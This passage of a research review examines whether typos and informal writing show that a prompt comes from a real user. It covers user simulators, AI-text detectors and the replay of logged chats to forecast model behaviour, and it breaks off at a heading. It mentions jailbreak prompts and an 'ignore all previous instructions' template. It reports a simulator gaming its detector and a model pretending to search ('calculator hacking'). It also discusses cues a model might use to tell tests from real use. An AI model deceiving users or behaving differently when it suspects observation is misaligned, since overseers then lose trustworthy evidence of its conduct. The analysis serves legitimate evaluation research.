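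The study mainly shows that real users are brief; it doesn't measure spelling. A query such as "Menneskets anatomi" leaves out the verb, which is a sensible way to save effort in a search box, but it contains no mistake.

How well search queries represent chat prompts depends on what people use the chatbot for. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 WildChat conversations, and it put 61.9% of the English ones under writing help or creative writing and only 6.3% under factual information. A request for a good cover letter needs more detail than a two-word search query can hold. People use Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which they reach through a search engine, more for looking things up. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple lookups made up 62.4% of its tasks at the start of April 2024 and 49.2% by the end of September.

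Even when people ask a chatbot for facts, they seem to write more fully than in a search box. More than 90% of the WhatsApp queries in *WaLLM* sought information, but only 11% were lists of keywords, about a quarter of the share in the Danish study. The two studies may have defined keyword queries differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Hussain and Nielbo warn that queries in conversational settings may differ, and they make no claim about languages other than Danish. Their results apply most safely to short factual lookups.

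### Who writes messily

Some of the mess depends on whom people think they are writing to. Zhang and Yu (2025) compared messages sent to human service agents and to chatbots in *Mind the Gap*, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 5.3% higher on grammar, 14.5% higher on politeness and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Scores for clarity, useful detail and strength of emotion did not differ reliably, so people seem to have given chatbots the same information in less careful sentences.

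The difference in grammar is small. Zhang and Yu published only relative figures, but another of their experiments implies an upper limit on the absolute difference. They had Claude rewrite messages to human agents in a more polished style, which raised the average grammar score by 56.9%. Since no score can exceed 5, the original messages averaged 3.2 or less. If these messages are typical of those in the main comparison, the 5.3% gap in grammar is at most 0.16 points on the five-point scale. By the same reasoning, the gap in politeness is at most 0.38 points.

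A language model did all the scoring, and it may have marked down short fragments that a human would accept in a chat. Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, could not release the messages for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot check the scores. People who reached a human may also have had different problems from those who reached a chatbot, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the problem and the listener. Politeness is also different from surface noise, since "Cancel my order." is blunt but grammatical.

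The direction of the result is still plausible. Zhang and Yu cite earlier research on services that mix chatbots and human agents. The research found that people wrote longer and more complex messages when they knew a human was involved, mainly because they cared about the impression they made. A contractor whose work a reviewer will read has a similar reason to write carefully, which someone alone with a chatbot lacks.

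People writing in a second language probably add to the noise, and WildChat appears to include many of them. Zhao and colleagues traced 21.6% of its users to the United States, 3.8% to the United Kingdom and 1.9% to Canada. Every other mainly English-speaking country had a smaller share than Canada, yet 53% of the messages are in English. Unless users in these countries sent far more messages than everyone else, much of the English in WildChat comes from places where most people grow up with another language. A grammar checker would find more missing articles and wrong prepositions in such messages, even if their writers were more careful than native speakers.

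Having users from many countries does not always make a log noisier than a curated set. OpenAssistant's volunteers also came from many countries, and only 56% of their messages are in English, so its English prompts may contain similar errors. But Alpaca and Dolly are entirely in English. The apparent gap could therefore depend on which curated set is used, even if people typed equally carefully.

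The device must matter too. Dictation replaces misspellings with wrong words more than autocorrect does. Speech recognition usually produces dictionary words, so a dictated prompt is unlikely to contain "teh", but it may contain "there" for "their" or run several sentences together, and a spellchecker would miss both errors.

Researchers could use WildChat to answer part of this question. Zhao and colleagues released the browser details sent with each message, including the browser's version and the languages it was set to accept. Researchers could use these to compare phone users with computer users, and people whose browsers prefer English with those whose browsers prefer Russian, but not to tell who dictated their messages.

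Individual habits probably matter more than membership in any of these groups. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations. They studied how people phrased their requests, such as a habitual "can you please" or "write me a", and ignored what the requests were about. Most people settled on a small set of phrases within a handful of conversations. Text patterns from their earliest prompts were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later.

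Hicke and Tomlinson found the same stability in Bing Copilot. Over six months, the average user's sentences grew by only 6% to 10%, while the difference between occasional and very active users was about ten times as large. Neither study measured spelling or capitals. But if people who start in lowercase stay in lowercase, a log's error rate depends mainly on which people it contains, and heavy users affect it more because they write more of the prompts. To correct for this, researchers would need to report error rates per person as well as per prompt.

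### Prompts that look clean or odd for other reasons

The sender of a logged prompt may have typed very little of it. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is 15 times the average for Alpaca and more than four times the average for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard deviation is 1,609, so a small number of very long messages pull the average up. Part of the length comes from the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits Russian and Chinese into more pieces than English, but much of the rest is probably pasted text. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues selected for steady work on a single task, the average message had only about 21 words.

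People often paste in text when they ask a chatbot for help with writing. According to Library Learning Space, which summarises a report on the use of ChatGPT, users ask the chatbot to change existing text rather than write something new in about two-thirds of writing tasks. A pasted article that has already been published makes the prompt look cleaner than the user's own typing, while a draft that needs correcting makes it look messier, even when the request itself has no errors.

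Researchers can separate some of this material. Zhu and colleagues used a version of WildChat that divides each opening prompt into the request, any supporting text, a role for the chatbot and the remaining phrasing. They ignored the supporting text because it could be anything a user quoted or pasted. A study of typos would have good reason to ignore it too, although it would lose the drafts that users wrote themselves.

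Code is easier to find, but only when it has the right markers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found 11,429 English-language Python conversations in WildChat by searching for the special characters that mark a block of code and name its language. This search misses code that users pasted without those markers, unless the chatbot's reply contains a marked block. A typo study that removed only marked code would therefore keep some unmarked code, and a spellchecker would flag its variable names as misspellings.

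Users also copy whole prompts from each other. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 occurrences of seven well-known "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Many were exact copies of versions circulating online, though a real person may have sent each one. The most common, Narotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

Much of the repetition in later WildChat data comes from prompts built on identical templates. Hicke and Tomlinson found that large numbers of these prompts caused huge spikes in traffic after September 2024. The prompts seem to come from programs that used the free chatbot to process data. The ten most common templates alone make up more than 15% of WildChat-4.8M, and nine of them appear mainly in those spikes. Some of the templates are for labeling names and concepts in financial text, and others are for checking whether a passage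 is a job advertisement.

Automated prompts can be messy too. One template for requesting long texts about films occurs 33,691 times and opens with "ignore all previous instructions and replies." Every sentence in its English instructions starts with a lowercase letter, as does the word "russian." Someone probably wrote the instructions once, in a hurry, and then used a program to send them repeatedly.

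The people behind two other templates seem to have been using WildChat's free service to produce curated data of their own. One template, with 44,020 copies, tells the chatbot to generate synthetic data that imitates different styles of thinking. The other, written in Vietnamese, asks for three questions and answers about a passage and appears 21,045 times.

Not every template comes from a program. The second most common one, with 145,547 copies, is an instruction to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and it is the only one of the top ten that isn't part of the spikes. A person can paste it and then add their own idea. Removing all templates would remove those ideas along with the automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson instead dropped everything from September 2024 onwards for their main analysis. The original WildChat release, which ends in April 2024, also avoids the spikes,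 but its data is older.

### How many real prompts contain no error

No study seems to have published the share of real prompts free of all five types of noise, but the average from Liu and colleagues allows a rough guess. If LanguageTool's flags were scattered at random, 1.3 flags per message would leave 27% of messages without any, and two per message would leave 14%. The true share is probably higher, because some flags are false alarms and errors tend to cluster in careless typists' messages, which leaves more of the other messages clean.

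In *WaLLM*, 91% of typed queries contained no spelling error, so correct spelling is very weak evidence that a prompt didn't come from a real user. Even if curated prompts never contained a misspelling, a correctly spelled prompt would have a likelihood ratio of 0.91, which would lower the probability that it came from a real user only from 50% to 48%. Using misspellings to tell the two sources apart would give an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Longer prompts would be easier to tell apart because they give a poor speller more chances to make a mistake.

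Logged prompts also look messier if lowercase openings and missing full stops count as noise. By that standard, "What is excise duty?" is the only clean one of the eight examples *WaLLM* gives of its message types.

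## Whether simulated users can reproduce the noise

If user simulators can write as messily as real people, a typo becomes weaker evidence of a real user. A convincing simulator has to make the kinds of errors people make, at about the same rate, and spread them unevenly across simulated users, since some people type carefully and others don't.

### Writing a real user's next message

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could continue a particular person's conversation. The researchers gave each model a WildChat user's first message and the chatbot's answer, then asked it to write the user's next message. They used nine models and 50 different instructions, but dropped four instructions that often produced unusable output. With 2,000 English conversations, the remaining 46 instructions produced 828,000 simulated messages. They compared these with the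 real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and style.

Most scores are correlations between simulated and real messages. For capital letters, a score of 1 would mean that the simulated message had many capitals exactly when the real one did, and 0 would mean no relationship. For comparison, 12 people did the same task as the models.

| Measure | Range across the nine models | Best instruction | Human imitators |
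|---|---|---|---|
| Share of letters that are capitals | 0.06–0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Mix of punctuation marks | 0.05–0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Share of words a spellchecker flags | 0.13–0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.07–0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Breadth of sentence structure | 0.03–0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Distance between related words | 0.05–0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The human imitators did far better on capitals, probably because capitalisation is a steady habit that is easy to notice. If the first message is entirely in lowercase, a person continues in lowercase. The models saw the same first message and were sometimes explicitly instructed to match its style, but they mostly went back to standard capitals.

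People had no clear advantage on misspellings. The human score of 0.25 is based on only 293 messages, so chance alone could move it by about 0.11 in either direction. Many typos are also accidents, and nobody can predict which message will contain one. Even the modest correlations may be partly due to names and technical terms, which a spellchecker flags in both the real and the simulated message when the simulator repeats them.

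The 12 imitators were authors of the paper, 11 of them students, rather than hired workers. Like contractors, they wrote the messages because a project required it. Their results suggest that contractors could reproduce a user's lowercase if they could see one of that user's messages, but contractors who invent prompts from scratch have no such example to copy.

Ivey and colleagues also used three of the models to simulate replies in 100,000 conversations. The more typos a user's first message contained, the less the simulated reply resembled the real one, but the effect was tiny. Ten extra flagged words per hundred lowered the average similarity by about 0.014 of a standard deviation.

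Correlations can't show whether a simulator makes too few errors overall, because one that made exactly half as many typos as the user in every message would still have a correlation of 1. The nine models are also long out of date.

### Error rates of seven simulated users

Liu and colleagues measured error rates directly and used newer models. They summarised the task in each of their 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each simulated user then pursued the same tasks in conversation with GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers used the grammar checker LanguageTool to count possible errors in the user's messages.

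Six of the seven simulated users were ordinary assistant models playing a role. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemma 3 each played both a generic "human user" and an informed one with a persona suited to the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes. All six prompts included a reminder that people make typos, punctuate imperfectly and type lazily, along with a warning not to overdo it. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on users' own messages, so it received no such instructions.

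The last column of this table measures how much each simulator's spread of errors differs from that of real users. The column before it is calculated from the published averages, assuming the error figures are counts per conversation.

| User | Words per conversation | Error figure | Flags per 100 words | Distance from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | 6.1 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 12.0 | 1.87 |
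| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 2.06 | 0.5 | 7.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 524 | 2.95 | 0.6 | 6.22 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.91 | 1.5 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 6.52 | 0.3 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 7.33 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 412 | 1.98 | 0.5 | 7.33 |

Liu and colleagues don't state a unit for the error figure, but it is probably a count per conversation. In their list of distances, they label it a number of errors, beside the numbers of turns and words per conversation. The distances and the error figures are also on the same scale, since the distance of 7.11 for the generic GPT-4o-mini is exactly 9.17 minus 2.06.

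The generic version of GPT-5.2 averaged 9.91, almost the same as real users, but what this means depends on the unit. If the figure is errors per conversation, the averages match only because GPT-5.2 wrote more than four times as many words, and it made about a quarter as many errors per word. If the figure is errors per hundred words, the average error rates are close.

Even then, GPT-5.2 would not have reproduced how errors are distributed across conversations. For example, if eight of ten real conversations contain no errors and the other two contain ten each, while ten simulated conversations contain two each, both sets average two errors per conversation. But if we rank each set from fewest to most errors and pair the conversations in order, the paired counts differ by 3.2 errors on average. This average is the Wasserstein distance, shown in the table's last column.

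The generic GPT-5.2's average is closer to that of real users than UserLM's is, with a difference of 0.74 compared with 1.60. But the distance between its distribution and that of real users is 4.02, compared with 1.87 for UserLM. UserLM therefore comes much closer to the real mixture of clean and messy conversations, possibly because GPT-5.2 received the same advice about laziness every time, whereas WildChat contains both careful and careless people. The distance alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's conversations were too similar to each other or too extreme.

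GPT-4o-mini was simply too tidy throughout, despite the instruction to type like a lazy person. Its distance equals the difference between the averages, which can happen only if its conversations are at least as clean as the real ones at every point when both sets are ranked by cleanliness. Gemma 3 was similar.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.2 makes the same kinds of errors as people, because Liu and colleagues don't break LanguageTool's flags down by type. A model told to type lazily might drop every capital and apostrophe but spell every word correctly. LanguageTool would then flag nearly every sentence, and the total could be close to the human one even though the text had no misspellings. LanguageTool records which rule each flagged passage breaks, and the researchers have published both the real and the simulated conversations, so anyone could compare the types of errors.

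Liu and colleagues compare errors across 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to songwriting. Subjects with more LanguageTool flags in real conversations tended to have more in simulated ones too, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.73. The generic GPT-5.2 had the highest correlation, ahead of UserLM at 0.58. But these correlations may be weak evidence about typing, because a conversation about computer hardware contains product names that LanguageTool doesn't recognise, whether a person or a model writes it.

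UserLM made about twice as many errors per word as real users, partly because its messages were shorter, so a missing capital or full stop counted for more. Per message, the rates were close, with 1.4 flagged errors for UserLM and 1.3 for real users. UserLM's vocabulary was also much more repetitive, so some of its flagged errors may be awkward wording from a small model rather than typo-like mistakes.

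Part of the test data came from WildChat, the collection UserLM was trained on, and Liu and colleagues say they expected UserLM to do better for that reason. Scoring the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations separately would show how much this helped.

### Training a model on the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM to write the user's side of a conversation, whereas developers usually fine-tune models to write the chatbot's side. The team took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM then learned to write each user message and to end the conversation, much as Suh and Chang's later simulators did. A conversation with two user messages provides three training examples, one for each message and one for the ending.

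This method does not treat typos separately. If people in WildChat often write "can u", the model learns that "u" is a likely word after "can". It can learn misspellings in the same way, along with the kinds of messages they tend to appear in.

The researchers started from a base version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. This worked better than starting from the assistant version. They suggest that the synthetic data used to train assistants differs too much from how users write. If so, the clean style of curated data makes assistants worse at imitating users, even when told to be messy.

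The larger version of UserLM had a perplexity of 4.33 on conversations from people outside its training set, compared with 21.40 for an assistant version of Llama 3 of the same size. Lower perplexity means it predicted real users' messages better, though not necessarily their spelling.

Naous and colleagues also tested whether the simulated messages would pass as human. They ran 2,000 opening messages from each simulator through Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a text. Real users' messages averaged 90%, and those from the larger UserLM averaged 80%. GPT-4o, playing a user, averaged 3%, and three other assistants averaged less than 1%. The assistants scored this low even though their instructions had asked for occasional typos.

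AI-text detectors are trained mainly on text written by assistants, so UserLM might pass because its writing doesn't sound like an assistant's, even if it doesn't quite sound like a person's either. The test also used only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, which excludes the very short prompts common in chat logs.

### A harder test for UserLM and its successor

In October 2026, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, introduced UserLM-2.0. They first trained it on users' messages, as before, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output. Their reward for each simulated conversation was:

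reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts answering like an assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator mentions. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation only when it has mentioned every requirement. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise.

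The researchers retrained this detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. When they left it unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages. Other detectors rated these conversations as less natural.

They also tried having a language model judge naturalness in place of the detector. Of the resulting conversations, 14% to 25% passed as natural, compared with 42% when they left naturalness out of the reward. A conversation passed if at least one of three detectors rated it as likely to be real, which is a lenient standard. They argue that naturalness consists of too many small features to list in an instruction, which may also explain why assistants do badly when told to type like a user.

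For the final test, Gul and colleagues used a newer version of Pangram and trained a dedicated detector for each simulator. The table shows how human the messages seemed on average, as a percentage. The first column comes from Naous and colleagues, and dashes mark combinations that nobody reported.

| Who wrote the messages | Pangram, 2025 | Pangram, 2026 | Dedicated detector, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
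| Real users | 90.2 | 85.1 | 96.4 |
| UserLM, larger version | 80.2 | 40.2 | 12.7 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | – | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| UserLM-2.0 | – | 59.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 8.3 | 0.3 |

UserLM's score halved between the two Pangram tests, while the score for real users fell by only five points. Besides using a newer version of Pangram, the second test joins several messages from a conversation instead of using only the first, which may also have affected the scores. Still, the drop suggests that UserLM did well at first partly because the older detector had seldom seen text like its output.

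The hardest test for a simulator is a detector trained on its own output. Such a detector gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average human-likeness score of only 9.4%. Reinforcement learning had improved the simulator's score on Pangram but lowered this one from 25.3% to 9.4%. Perhaps the simulator had developed patterns that got past the detectors it trained against but were easy for a new detector to learn. UserLM-2.0 therefore imitates users well only when the detector hasn't been trained on its output.

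None of these scores measures spelling alone. Gul and colleagues don't count typos, and the detectors could have relied on other differences even if the simulated typos perfectly matched real ones. Real users used a median of 34 words per requirement they mentioned, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In conversations of up to six turns, real users had mentioned 56% of what they wanted by the end of their first message, while two other assistants playing users had mentioned 70% to 77%.

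Simple requests were much easier to imitate. When the task had one requirement, 95% of UserLM-2.0's conversations passed as natural, as did 36% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. With seven requirements, the figures fell to 53% and 3%. A longer conversation gives a detector more evidence than a one-line prompt in lowercase, which may reveal almost nothing about who wrote it.

### What human judges noticed

Chen and colleagues tested whether annotators could pick out the real customer in 500 pairs of customer-service chats. The annotators picked correctly more than 98% of the time when a general assistant played the customer, and 61.8% of the time when a model fine-tuned on real chats did. They were right 49.5% of the time for the final simulator, after reinforcement learning, where guessing would give 50%.

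The annotators marked the assistants' chats as lacking imperfections, giving too much information and being too cooperative. They also often marked them as too neatly organised. The assistants said something out of character in roughly 40% of cases, but sudden breaks in emotion were rare.

Since most of the assistants' chats had several of these faults at once, the marks can't show which one gave the assistants away. The final simulator's training offers a clue. Its reinforcement learning rewarded a valid output format, the customer's final level of interest, and the rise and fall of that interest during the chat, but not typos or casual style. Yet this stage removed what remained of the annotators' ability to pick out the human, and they complained less often about missing imperfections.

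One explanation is that "imperfection" covers hesitation, vagueness and changes of mind as well as misspellings. Another is that annotators who found the customer's behaviour believable stopped looking for faults in the writing. In either case, an assistant that added typos but was always cooperative would probably still have failed the test.

The chats may also be weak evidence about English typing. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, so the customers probably wrote in Chinese. In Chinese, a typing mistake usually produces a wrong character rather than a misspelled word.

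### Typos on request

Asking a simulator for typos is the easiest way to get them, but a mild request may achieve very little, as the results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 show. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* includes a much stronger request, which tells a simulated user to misspell roughly one word in five. The WhatsApp users in *WaLLM* misspelled a little more than one word in a hundred, so a model that followed this instruction would misspell words about 15 times as often.

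Such an instruction may still be useful, because a developer who wants a chatbot to cope with terrible typing has good reason to exaggerate. The same paper measures simulators by how good an assistant they help to train. It compares copies of one assistant, each trained with a different simulator, on tasks from real WildChat users. The assistant trained with role-played users of varied personalities, such as impatient ones, beat the one trained with a plain role-played user 57% of the time. It lost 59% of the time to an assistant whose simulator had learned from WildChat messages. Varied role-play therefore helped, but less than real examples did. The comparison doesn't separate typos from the other traits, so it can't show how much of either advantage comes from spelling.

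A simulator could make typos at the right rate but of the wrong kinds. In Sperduti and Moreo's terms, its misspellings might be recognisably synthetic rather than natural. The swapped, missing and doubled letters in the instruction all imitate typing slips. They leave out most errors that come from not knowing a spelling, as well as wrong words such as "loose" for "lose" and grammatical errors such as "they wants".

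The word "library" shows how much the cause of a misspelling matters. A program can swap two neighbouring letters in six ways, drop a letter in seven ways and double one in seven ways. That gives 20 misspellings, including "lbirary", "librry" and "libraryy". A program that chooses among them at random will write "libary" one time in 20, whereas a person who doesn't know the spelling may write "libary" every time.

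A person who writes "libary" will probably write it again two messages later. A program that adds typos at random is more likely to spell the word correctly the next time or misspell it in a new way. This difference can show up in a long conversation but not in a single prompt.

Spelling software also changes which errors remain in a prompt. A phone will often correct "libraryy" before the user sends it, but it may leave "its" for "it's" alone because both are real words. A program that simulates typos by swapping letters produces mostly non-words, which autocorrect is best at catching. Real prompts from phones should therefore have a higher ratio of wrong words to non-words than simulated prompts do.

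Language models are trained on a great deal of misspelled text, so they can probably produce familiar errors such as "teh" and "recieve" on request, whereas a simple program would choose letters at random. The same training might lead them to overuse these errors, if they produce the typos that people discuss most often instead of the ones people make most often. No study seems to have compared a role-playing model's misspellings with real users' misspellings word by word.

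A simulator trained on logs has the best chance of reproducing users' misspellings, since it learns each one in context. Naous and colleagues split WildChat by user, so nobody whose messages trained UserLM appears in the test set. Researchers could count how many of UserLM's misspellings also occur in the test users' messages, then do the same for GPT-5.2 and for a program that swaps letters at random.

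## Whether a user-written prompt means that a user is present

Anyone with a log of real user messages can reuse them, typos included, instead of imitating them. The people who wrote those messages have already had their answers, so concluding from a typo that a user is present means inferring both that a user wrote the text and that this user is waiting for the answer. Typos and informal writing are direct evidence only about the first.

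Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 1,000 prompts: 400 from live users, 200 user-written prompts that a developer is reusing from a log, and 400 curated ones. If 30% of the user-written prompts and 3% of the curated ones contain a misspelling, then 120 live, 60 reused and 12 curated prompts contain one. A misspelling therefore raises the probability that a user wrote the prompt from 60% to 94%, but raises the probability that a user is present only from 40% to 63%. Further typos can't raise the probability that a user is present above 67%, because they are equally common in live and reused prompts, and there are two live prompts for every reused one.

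Authorship and presence can also come apart in the other direction, as when a student pastes in an exam question:

| | A live user is waiting | No live user is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A user wrote the text | Ordinary chat message | Logged prompt reused for training or testing |
| Someone or something else wrote it | Pasted exam question | Contractor-written or synthetic prompt |

### Logged prompts as training data

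OpenAI trained on its customers' prompts before it released ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it might train on their data. It did not use prompts from customers who had built its models into their own products through the API, which lets software send prompts to a model.

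One stage of InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts from customers and hired labelers, paired with answers the labelers wrote. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. In that stage the model wrote its own answers to real customers' messages, but no customer would ever see those answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their training data, also counts about 41,000 customer prompts and 10,000 labeler prompts in the comparisons that taught OpenAI's system which answers people prefer. The survey found no such details for GPT-4 or later models.

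Zheng and colleagues tested whether conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M make good training data. They chose the 45,000 conversations mentioned earlier because OpenAI or Anthropic models had written the answers, and another 39,000 because users had voted for the answers. Neither criterion concerns how the user wrote. The model trained on the 45,000 scored 6.03 on MT-bench, a test of conversational ability, while Vicuna, trained on more than ten times as much text, scored 6.17. The researchers concluded that the prompts were about as good as ShareGPT's, and suggested selecting prompts from the log and generating better answers to them.

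Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, similarly had more than 50 open models answer user prompts from WildChat and turned some of the results into a public fine-tuning set. A message that someone typed once to ChatGPT may therefore have dozens of later answers, none of them meant for that person.

In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI reported the sources of its training data. Of the 939,344 prompts used for fine-tuning, 100,000 came from WildChat and 9,500 from No Robots, and a language model wrote about 285,000 using invented personas. WildChat also supplied 100,000 of the 425,145 prompts in a later stage, which trained the model to favour the better of two answers. The researchers considered real users' queries important for general chat.

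If 30% of the WildChat prompts and 3% of the others had a misspelling, more than half of the misspelled prompts in the fine-tuning set would come from WildChat users. A misspelling in this set would be moderately good evidence that a user wrote the prompt, but none of those users would still be waiting for an answer.

Developers continue to train on chat logs. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that scores other models' answers. The model's 150,000 fine-tuning examples include a small number of real queries from chat platforms. The AI company Reflection used WildChat for its Beam model (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Beam learned from two models, and conversations that began with WildChat prompts made up 15% of the examples and 25% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data for one of them.

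Only the start of each Beam conversation came from a real user. A user simulator wrote the later user messages, in conversations of up to 32 turns. If the simulator behaved like the models that Ivey and colleagues tested, a conversation that opened in lowercase might switch to standard capitalization. A real person's typos in the first message would not indicate who wrote the second.

### How filtering changes the noise

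Developers usually filter a log before training on it, but the published filters mostly remove whole prompts and don't change the spelling in the rest. For example, the *Tulu 3* researchers removed prompts that were empty or contained certain keywords, such as "OpenAI". For InstructGPT, according to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI removed duplicates and prompts with personal information, and limited how many prompts each user could contribute. The limit stops a few heavy users from determining the error rate.

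A smaller collection shows what careful selection does. Paleka (2025), in *WildChat-2k-TypeTopic*, describes the raw WildChat log as full of typos, nonsense and text in other languages. To get a cleaner set, Paleka had a language model remove prompts that were:

- not in English
- meaningless, such as random characters or a bare "hello"
- incomplete, such as "Fix this code" without any code
- impossible for a text-only model
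- part of a longer exchange, such as a text game
- longer than 800 characters

Paleka then removed near-duplicates, sampled across task types and subjects, and checked the result by hand, which left 1,880 prompts. None of these steps corrected spelling, and an example on the dataset's page still has "spanish" in lowercase.

Selection can still change the error rate. A language model may classify a badly garbled prompt as meaningless, so selection probably removes the worst typing and keeps milder slips. The length limit also reduces the share of prompts that contain a misspelling, even if everyone types equally well, because shorter prompts have fewer words to misspell. Half of the selected prompts have at most 116 characters, roughly 20 words.

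Other filters remove some of the most casual messages. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests how well models explain their own behaviour, takes its training data mostly from WildChat. The researchers dropped very short prompts because these tend to produce simple, generic answers, and kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters to reduce the number of automated ones. For Beam, Reflection kept no more than three identical prompts per cluster. Removing duplicates makes the noise more representative. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* starts from a version of WildChat that excludes conversations automated tools had flagged as toxic, which probably removes some slang too.

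No study seems to have counted errors in the same log before and after filtering. The effect of filtering could be small, or it could account for much of the apparent difference between logs.

### Replaying a conversation with a new model

Developers also use logs to test models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how an unreleased OpenAI model would behave.

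The researchers first draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model and delete everything after each message. The new model then writes the next answer, under conditions as close to normal use as they can manage. An automated audit searches these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds, such as lying about a search. The resulting rates are forecasts, which the researchers compare with results from the same graders on the new model's real conversations if OpenAI releases it.

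If someone had sent GPT-5.2 the invented request about a cover letter in January 2026, OpenAI could give GPT-5.4 the same message two months later, with "teh libary" still in it. The user would probably have sent off the application by then, and only the graders would process the new answer.

A replayed request has the same text as the original, so spelling can't distinguish them. If the replayed prompts are a random sample of live prompts, misspellings are equally common in both, and the likelihood ratio of a misspelling is 1. The same is true of missing capitals, slang and anything else in the user's wording.

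Filtering can upset this balance. If 30% of live prompts contain a misspelling but only 20% of the prompts in a filtered, replayed set do, a misspelling gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a live user, which would raise an even chance to 60%. But this evidence comes from how the prompts were selected, and it still can't distinguish a particular prompt from its own replay.

### How often a model takes a replay for a test

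Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. GPT-5.2 had also written the answers in these conversations, but it classified each conversation in a fresh context. A separate monitor checked how often the model's reasoning while answering mentioned being in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

| Conversations | Classified as tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
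|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00% | 0.000% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0.000% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.000% |

GPT-5.2 classified about 95% of the replayed conversations as real use. The conversations had begun with real users, but no user was waiting for the new answer, so whether GPT-5.2 was right depends on what "real use" means. Its classifications would distinguish replayed conversations from real ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.499). Its reasoning suggested that it recognised traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

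OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, concludes that models don't seem able to tell replayed conversations from real ones. The evidence is strong for this classifier, but the test doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Nobody trained the classifier to spot replays, and Gul and colleagues found that a detector trained on one simulator's output could catch what general detectors missed.

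Two features of the experiment may also have concealed clues that a conversation is a replay. First, the researchers removed identifying information from both the real and the replayed conversations. In live use, a model sees the names that a user typed, so any visible gaps or placeholders left by the removal could reveal a replay. Second, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, an older model has written the earlier answers, which may contain clues unrelated to the user's spelling.

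Tool results can also reveal that a conversation is a replay. A coding assistant may need to open files that have since changed or search a website that now returns something else. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 conversations between OpenAI's employees and a coding agent. A language model simulated the tools, and a detector compared a real continuation with a simulated one. At first the detector mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the researchers gave the language model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to outside services. Both continuations followed the same user message, so the difference had come from the tools.

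The forecasts are indirect evidence that models treat replayed prompts much like live ones. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, not to changes in what users wrote.

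### Replaying WildChat

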